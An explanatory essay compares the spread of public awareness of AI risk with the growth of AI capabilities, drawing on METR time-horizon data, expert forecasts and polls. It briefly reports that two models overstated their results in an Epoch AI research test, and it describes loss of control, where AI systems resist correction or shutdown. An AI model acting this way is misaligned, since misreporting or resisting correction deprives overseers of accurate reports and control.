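# Can public awareness of AI risk spread fast enough to match the growth of AI capabilities?

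## What would it mean for public awareness to keep pace with AI?

Public awareness of AI risk is the extent to which people know and worry about the harm that artificial intelligence could do. For a long time, only a small group of researchers and writers discussed the subject. Then in May 2023, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) recounts, many of the field's best-known scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ("P(doom)" is shorthand for a guess at the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.) Such warnings now reach large audiences, but AI systems have also improved fast. The question is whether publics and governments can learn of the danger and act on it while acting still helps. Much of the confusion around this question comes from people using "awareness"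 to describe different things they measure.

### Which dangers, and why the largest have a deadline

"AI risk" is a loose label for several dangers. Misuse is deliberate harm, such as using an AI system to help design a pathogen or break into a power company's network. Accidents are unintended harms, such as when a system people depend on fails or a company lets a dangerous model leak. Job loss means that AI replaces human labour faster than people can find other work. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. Other lists group the risks differently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) uses a list that puts job automation and arms races under competitive pressure, on the reasoning that a competitor in a hurry will deploy unsafe systems.

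Experts take several of these dangers seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants answer, see how the group answered and then answer again. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, charted expert estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. The estimate was highest for dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%), followed by cyberattacks and weapons (21%), and lowest for false information (12.8%).

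Timing matters for all of these, but not equally. A government that reacts late to job losses can still pay or retrain the people who lost their jobs, but nobody can legislate after an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Measures to prevent one therefore have a deadline. Some insiders think it is close. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a real chance that people will disastrously and irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term". Others think the deadline is decades away or doubt that there is one.

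### From hearing of a danger to protection from it

There are several steps between someone first hearing of a danger and a law guarding against it, and each must be measured separately. The table lists these steps, with figures for an invented country of 1,000 adults.

| Step | How to check it | Invented country |
|---|---|---|
| Having heard | Ask: "Have you heard that AI could be dangerous?" | 900 have |
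| Unprompted awareness | Ask what dangers the country faces, without mentioning AI | 80 name AI |
| Concern | Ask: "Does AI worry you?" | 600 say yes |
| Salience | Ask which issues will decide people's votes | 30 put AI near the top |
| Demand for action | Ask: "Should the government restrict AI?" | 650 say yes |
| Binding rules in force | Read the statute book | none |

A journalist could truthfully report either that nine in ten of these people know about the danger or that three in a hundred will vote on it. The figures do not fall steadily down the column. More people report worry when a question mentions AI than would have raised the subject themselves. Saying yes to a pollster is also easy, whereas a ranking makes people weigh AI against rents and hospitals. A politician in this country can see 650 adults who favour restrictions but only 30 who might punish inaction.

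Some of the 600 adults worried about AI will be thinking of their jobs or fake videos, and may never have thought about extinction. The number of people worried about AI in general is therefore an upper limit on the number worried about its largest risks.

The steps also don't have to come in order. Governments sometimes regulate a hazard on expert advice when few voters have heard of it. A binding rule can be weak or go unenforced, so even the bottom row of the table doesn't guarantee protection.

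### Comparing dates instead of growth rates

Comparing the growth rates of public awareness and AI capability is misleading because awareness is a share of the population, which cannot exceed 100%. If awareness starts at 10% and doubles every year, it reaches 80% after three years and cannot double again. Researchers often measure AI capability by its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes half the time. This measure has no built-in ceiling. A time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every year reaches 8 hours after three years, 16 after four and 32 after five. A comparison of growth rates would therefore show awareness falling behind in the fourth year, when nearly everyone was already aware. Early on, the same comparison overstates progress, since a rise from 1% to 3% triples awareness but leaves 97% of people unaware.

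There is no exchange rate between hours of time horizon and percentage points of awareness either. What can be compared is time with time. Let A be the number of years until enough people are worried to move a government. Let L be the response lag, the time from widespread public worry to binding rules in force, and let D be the number of years until the deadline. Protection arrives in time if

A + L < D.

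If worry takes three more years to spread in a country and the law takes another four to follow, the country would meet a deadline ten years away with three years to spare but miss one five years away by two years, even if awareness had seemed to rise quickly.

The inequality is a simplification. Officials can draft rules while the public is still forming an opinion, in which case A and L overlap and their sum overstates the wait. The deadline is probably a stretch of years over which the chances of a successful response shrink, rather than a single day. It can also move. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" as companies come close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to make that possible. Buying time means raising D, but the signatories added that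 the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. Somebody has to build those tools first, which also takes time.

### The S-curve

How long A might be depends on how ideas spread. Diffusion, the spread of an idea, a product or a piece of news through a population over time, usually follows an S-curve: slow at first, fastest near the middle, slow again as few people remain to be reached. The standard formula for it is the logistic function,

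p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(-r(t - t0))).

Here p(t) is the share of people who know at time t, t0 is the moment when half of people know, and r sets the speed. The shape follows from a simple model of word of mouth, in which people who know tell people who do not, so the share grows at the rate r × p × (1 − p). Growth is slow when few people know or few are left to tell, and fastest when half the population knows.

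If r = 1.1 per year and t0 = 4 years, the formula gives about 1% at the start, 4% after one year, 10% after two, 25% after three, 50% after four, 75% after five and 90% after six. The odds (the share who know divided by the share who do not) triple every year, although the percentage rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/r years, which is four years here and would be eight if r were half as large.

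Two cautions apply when fitting this curve to polls. First, each step in the table above has its own curve, so a fit to one tells little about another. In the invented country, nearly everyone has heard of the risk, but salience has barely begun to rise. Second, the formula assumes that everyone will eventually be persuaded. If the idea instead stalls at 40% of the population because the rest have heard it and remain unpersuaded, the early figures look much the same. With the same r, and a midpoint chosen so that both curves start from the same level, the stalled curve reaches 8.8% after two years, against 10% for the curve that continues to 100%. That gap is smaller than the margin of error in a poll of 1,000 people. By year four, the figures are 29% and 50%. Early data can therefore show that an idea is spreading quickly without showing how far it will spread.

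### Awareness is not accuracy

People can be well aware of a danger that turns out to be small. If AI posed no serious existential risk, the public would be right to ignore the warnings, and awareness would have no deadline to meet. Experts have not settled how large the risk is. Scribner notes that there is no scientific method for determining the odds, and the guesses Scribner collected vary widely. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, says 10% to 20% but calls such figures gut feeling. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers doom much less likely than nuclear holocaust.

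Survey results depend heavily on who answers and what they are asked. The largest survey is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London. The team emailed 99,516 randomly selected authors who had posted AI papers on a public preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024, and kept 4,260 completed responses from June and July 2024. An open question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 non-blank answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

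The category is narrow, which matters a little because related worries were counted separately. Worries about alignment and control (whether AI systems do what people want) made up another 4.0%, and advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment each had a small category. Since one answer could fall into as many as three categories, all of these together account for at most 12% of answers, which is still a small minority.

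Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, had very different views. In February 2026, 59 of them estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 and agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with the middle half of answers between 14% and 50%. Most of these people have built careers on the belief that the risk deserves attention, and the organisers warned of that skew. Several respondents distinguished between the two outcomes, including one who put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

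The 3% is a share of people and the 25% is a probability, so the gap between them doesn't measure disagreement. An older survey helps separate the effect of the question from the effect of the sample. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers, recruited like UCL's through their publications, estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kauk reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. So researchers of broadly the same kind rarely name extinction as their main worry, but give it around a 5% chance when asked for a number. These answers are compatible, because someone can believe in a 5% risk of extinction and still worry more about the misinformation they already see. The choice of sample also matters a great deal, since the lowest answer among the summit's attendees was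 5%, the same as the researchers' median.

Each style of question has its critics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* included the criticism that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm, and O'Donovan and colleagues object that it treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a co-author of the UCL survey presents it as useful for showing what researchers perceive as risky rather than for forecasting. But a question that allows only one worry is also biased, because a danger that every respondent ranked second would not appear in the results. The UCL figure measures experts' unprompted awareness, and it is low for a group that has surely heard the warnings.

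It is also unclear which group to trust. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, which would make their lack of concern less informative. But the UCL team draws on a sociological finding that points the other way: the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. Opinions may also have changed. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that the UCL answers predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply. In a survey covered by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, over half the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development at the frontier, though they could do so for reasons unrelated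 to extinction.

Even if the chance of losing everything were 5% rather than the summit's 25%, that would be reason enough to ask whether the public can be warned in time.

### Four answers

People who accept that there is reason to worry still disagree about which part of the inequality A + L < D matters most.

Some people think awareness is spreading too slowly, and that A + L will overshoot the deadline. Many are pessimistic about the institutional part of the sum. When the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world of 2035, only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

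A more hopeful view is that awareness will catch up as AI becomes visible, because people who see the systems work and go wrong need less persuading. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly predicts that beliefs about AI risk will converge as the risks become more apparent. Whether awareness catches up in time depends on whether the risks become apparent before the deadline or only when it arrives.

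Society may also have more time than capability curves suggest. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology" that will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to put inventions to use. O'Donovan and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that most researchers see AI this way. Those results are evidence of what researchers believed in 2024, but only weak evidence of how large D is.

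A lack of public awareness may not be what is preventing a slowdown. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) covers five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI is moving too fast or should slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. The Trump administration has still rejected a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gives the Treasury's argument as "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If this kind of rivalry is what holds governments back, an agreement with China might change far more than another ten-point rise in concern in American polls.

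## How fast is AI advancing, and how much time might that leave?

D, the number of years until the deadline, depends largely on how quickly AI systems improve. The best-known measure of that improvement is the time horizon, published by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Many of the forecasts people argue about start from METR's chart of time horizons, but people often misread the chart, and METR has been running short of tasks hard enough to extend it.

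### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure a task's length, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish the task as fast as they can. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful runs of one hour and four hours make a two-hour task. AI agents then attempt the same task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

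Next, METR fits a curve to each model's passes and fails. In a March note on its modelling, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon (the task length at which p is one half) and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. This is the logistic function again, but falling instead of rising, and with the logarithm of task length in place of time. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 1.2 hours and 30% of the time on tasks that take 48 hours.

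METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. It is often misread as how long an AI system can run unattended, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and results vary widely among tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model passed every attempt on about a third of the tasks near that length and failed every attempt on another third. The tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs, with clearer criteria for success, and METR compares them to what a new hire, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in the time.

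### The record so far

In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon at the frontier had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the trend again. The doubling time for the whole period was still 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Some of that speed-up comes from the new tasks, since the old set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. The new estimates also raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by more than half. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and to a lesser extent to a change in the software that runs the tests.

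| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | above the test's reliable range |

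From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about two hundredfold in 35 months, or one doubling every four and a half months. Many people still quote METR's first figure for Opus 4.6, 14.5 hours, but METR lowered it to 12 in March after fixing a mistake, as the forum commenter tdko noted. An extra term in the fitting procedure had made every curve too shallow, which inflated the estimates for the strongest models.

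AI has advanced faster than some professional forecasters expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours.

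METR's trend in AI time horizons is less sensitive to uncertainty about how long tasks take humans than the individual horizon estimates are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

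Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes recent progress look stronger. The horizon doubled roughly every six months between GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.7, mostly in the easier range below 30 minutes. It then doubled every three months or slightly longer between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6, in the harder range above that.

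### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. The test has no tasks over 30 hours. Of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, people have finished only five under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the other 26. Such estimates are rough. METR found in its March note that four in five fall within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the tasks listed as longest are also likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

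With so few long tasks, a handful can change the result substantially. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. METR suspects chance rather than cheating, since the model happened to do very well on a few public tasks about optimising code. Giving Opus 4.6 a perfect score on every task shorter than 15 minutes also lowers its horizon, to 9 hours, even though its scores have improved. This is because a few odd failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which extended it to longer tasks.

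By February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged test as nearly saturated. In May, METR added the early Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the figure for that model is best understood as a minimum. In June, METR (2026) tested its successor, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, but it also misread subtle instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended research task. METR judged the advance roughly on trend.

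In November METR updated the chart with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but judgement lags behind coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

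### Measures that don't rely on timed tasks

Companies first train a language model to predict text, then to follow instructions or solve problems. Pretraining loss is the model's average error when predicting text held back from training. It is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations that would produce the same uncertainty. Researchers can keep measuring loss as models improve, even after models become too capable for METR's tasks to measure.

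In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He argued that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the help this would give competitors. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times faster.

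These data don't show that AI is improving seven times faster, because they come from one company and nobody has a fixed rate for converting loss into abilities. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line is a one-time catch-up and should flatten. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve problems.

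Broader indexes of capability show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use extra output, meaning the text they generate while working on a problem. The evidence for an earlier acceleration is broader. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the time companies began training models to reason at length. The exception was a test that allows only five code submissions and no outside tools.

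One measure of AI progress is how quickly open problems in mathematics are solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. Mathematicians had chosen these problems and failed to solve them long before AI could attempt them, so the result is hard to dismiss as an artefact of a benchmark. However, proofs are unusually easy to check, which makes mathematics one of the subjects where reinforcement learning works best.

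### Where the models still fall short

Progress looks much slower on work that is harder to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models, some newer and some older, some of Epoch AI's actual work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

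*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports the largest discrepancy. It compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google have published on how long a task their models can handle in real work inside the companies. Using an 80% success rate throughout, it found that the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

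A constant 33-fold discount would delay the dates by less than two years, because it amounts to about five doublings of 131 days each. Naam's more damaging finding is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did. If that continues, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to when AI could do a researcher's whole job. Four months is a short record compared with several years of benchmark data, but it covers real-world performance, which is what people want to know about.

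### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The shortest forecasts depend on a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a large part of AI research and help build better systems, which then do even more of it. If this happens, extrapolating from past trends would underestimate future progress.

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the company gave METR unusual access. According to a summary by the blogger Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz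 adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

The wide range is one reason for caution. Another is that the case comes from one company, and outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Measuring the effect from outside has also become difficult. In a randomised trial by METR, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. A follow-up pointed to a speed-up, but the estimate of its size was unreliable because some programmers declined to take part or held back work they expected AI to accelerate. Finally, when METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, it thought the model unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

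### Forecasts, and three candidate deadlines

Researchers who look at this evidence still disagree by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, is at the early end. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. They put the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one lab, so the forecast depends heavily on the feedback loop.

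The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of another decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change, so the new forecast depends on AI's success with proofs carrying over to work that is harder to check. METR's *Notes* include an older and simpler model with a similar timeline. Built by the researcher Thomas Kwa in February 2026, it has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

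Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast in November, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. But he still saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

These forecasts suggest three candidate deadlines, counted from December 2026.

| Candidate deadline | D | Event expected by then | Evidence that favours it |
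|---|---|---|---|
| Early: end of 2027 | 1 year | AI can replace the best AI researchers | AI already seems to speed up AI research |
| Middle: end of 2030 | 4 years | AI matches the best experts in every field | Long-standing mathematical problems fell quickly |
| Late: end of 2040 | 14 years | Full automation | Models still do badly at real, messy work |

These forecasts are about different events, which makes the disagreement look a little larger than it is. Someone could expect AI to replace AI researchers in 2027 and still expect full automation to take many more years, since building a robot that can fix a boiler is a different problem from writing a program that can run an experiment. The probabilities also matter more than the medians. A person who agrees with Erdil should still plan for a one-in-five chance of having about two years.

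Different risks could arrive at different times, so none of these dates is a deadline for all of them. A model could help someone attack a power network long before any model could replace a researcher, so protection against misuse may need to come sooner, and some of it is arguably already late. Job losses would come after AI becomes able to do the work, particularly if organisations are slow to adopt it, and governments could still respond afterwards.

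The deadline for preventing loss of control could come before or after AI becomes able to do AI research. It could come earlier because rules about how companies may automate that research are of little use once they have done so, and inspectors need time to learn the job. It could come later if the first systems able to do the research turn out to be controllable, or if companies keep people in charge of each step. A working agreement on limits would also delay the capability itself. Pachocki proposed that companies set these limits based partly on pretraining loss and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures for setting limits but argues that loss alone would be inadequate.

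### The public is looking at last season's models

The public can only react to AI capabilities that are already somewhat out of date. METR recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and Anthropic released the model 47 days later, on 9 November. In that time, time horizons would grow by 28% if they double every 131 days, or by 44% if they double every 89 days. The true gap is longer, because the model existed before METR saw it and Anthropic's researchers kept working until the release. OpenAI's chart of pretraining loss also includes an internal model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit.

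Independent testing adds another delay. A METR evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not promise to cover every notable model. Months into 2026, its chart was missing GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Journalists then have to report the result, and people have to notice it. Someone who last tried a chatbot in February 2025 and found it clumsy is judging AI by systems with a time horizon of about one hour, but the most capable systems had passed sixteen hours by the spring of 2026.

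A two-month delay between labs having a capability and the public seeing it is about a sixth of the time left if the deadline is the end of 2027, but it hardly matters if the deadline is in 2040.

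## How far has awareness of AI risk spread, and how fast?

Even if people judge AI by outdated models, they could be learning of the danger quickly, but polls give mixed evidence on this. In one small American survey, the share of people who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of human extinction rose almost fivefold between December 2022 and August 2026. When pollsters instead asked directly about AI ending the human race, about as many Americans were worried in April 2026 as three years earlier. Hardly anyone names AI as the issue they most want politicians to talk about.

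### What people name without prompting

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that hopes greater awareness will lead to regulation, has surveyed Americans five times. It recruits 300 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asks them to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It counts people as aware if their list includes AI or a similar term, such as "robots" or "computers" but not "technology".

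In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, 7% named AI. The share rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026. That is an increase from about 21 people in 300 to about 102.

The samples are small, so the margin of error is about 3 points for the earliest figure and 5 for the latest. The overall rise of 27 points is much too large to be chance, but the changes between consecutive figures are less certain. The 3-point rise between 2023 and 2024 could easily be noise. The latest rise, 10 points in eight months, has a margin of about 7 points, so the true pace could be from 4 to 26 points a year. The Observatory thinks awareness is growing faster than in the previous two years, perhaps as fast as after ChatGPT's launch, but acknowledges that five data points leave this uncertain.

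The Observatory also warns that some participants don't take the questions seriously or contradict themselves, and that the 34% is not very meaningful on its own. Prolific's users are volunteers who spend time online, so they probably see more news about AI than most people. Because participants name three events, someone who considers AI a very unlikely cause of extinction can still put it third. These flaws affect the individual percentages more than the trend, since all five surveys share them.

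The polling company YouGov asks a similar question but has people choose up to three possible causes of human extinction from a list. In Britain, YouGov (2023) found that the share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. No other cause gained ground between 2022 and 2023. But only about one in ten Britons expected an extinction event in their lifetime, a share that had not risen since the year before.

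YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 16% of Americans chose AI from a list when asked the question in August 2025. AI came fifth, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Four months later, 24% named AI in response to the Observatory's open question. The higher figure is odd, because seeing AI on a list should make people more likely to think of it. One explanation is that the ten other causes on YouGov's list drew answers away from AI. Another is that Prolific's users are unusually aware of AI, in which case 34% is too high for the country as a whole.

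There is less evidence about trends outside the United States. In Britain, support for government contingency plans against threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry had grown after a week of warnings about AI in September 2026. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that comparable figures over many years are rare anywhere because most surveys of opinion on AI are done only once. None of these series covers China, which the US Treasury gives as its reason not to pause, so they can't show whether worry is growing there.

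### Worry when a pollster asks

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the results since 2021. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

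The question itself could explain some of this flatness. A person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. The phrase "daily life" also suggests chatbots and job applications more than extinction.

YouGov polls ask how much people worry that AI "will cause the end of the human race". YouGov first put the question to 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and retested it on 1,000 people a few days later. It asked again that November (YouGov, 2023) and in March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the result for late 2024, and YouGov's *AI* (2026) gives the one for spring 2026.

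| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7 to 11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points over about a year and a half and then recovered. Most of these polls have a margin of error of about 4 points, so both changes are probably real. But over the full three years, concern barely changed, and the share who were *very* concerned went from 19% to 18%. The longest time horizon of any AI system grew about two hundredfold over the same period.

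Polls from September 2026 found much more worry. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned.

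Concern probably did not jump by 28 points between April and September. Only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, while 18% of YouGov's said they were not sure. Excluding these respondents narrows the gap to 20 points, with 74% concerned in Quinnipiac's poll and 54% in YouGov's. The wording could explain much of the rest, because it is easier to worry that AI *could potentially threaten* survival than that it *will cause* the end of the human race. Some of the gap may also be a real increase after the summer's warnings about rogue AI agents. But when Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, the share who answered "more harm" went from 55% to 53%.

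The 73% are not all worried about losing control of AI either. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

### How questions and samples change the numbers

YouGov's retest in April 2023 shows how much the wording of a question can affect the answers. Early in the survey, 43% of people said they were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. Later, 66% of the same sample said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons fears extinction, but naming a cause makes the danger easier to imagine. A quarter said they were concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. Some of the 46% who were concerned about AI were probably also responding to the suggestion.

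Other features of the survey mattered less than critics had expected. The first poll had asked about a pause in AI development, and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", before it asked about extinction. In the retest, YouGov moved the pause question to the end, asked about eight other causes and let people say it was impossible for AI to end humanity. The result was still 46%. YouGov also tried three versions of the pause question. Support for a six-month pause was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question cited the technology leaders who had called for one, and 60% when it also included their critics' arguments. The version citing technology leaders had drawn 69% support in the first poll only days earlier, and that 8-point gap was larger than any difference between the three wordings.

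Small changes in wording can also make survey results hard to compare over time. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology", rather than AI, ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. In the table above, this figure would appear as a dip, but the new wording could explain all of it. Pew's series has a similar problem. Roser (2026) notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that Pew's 2021 question began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". This makes Pew's 2021 and 2026 results less comparable than they appear.

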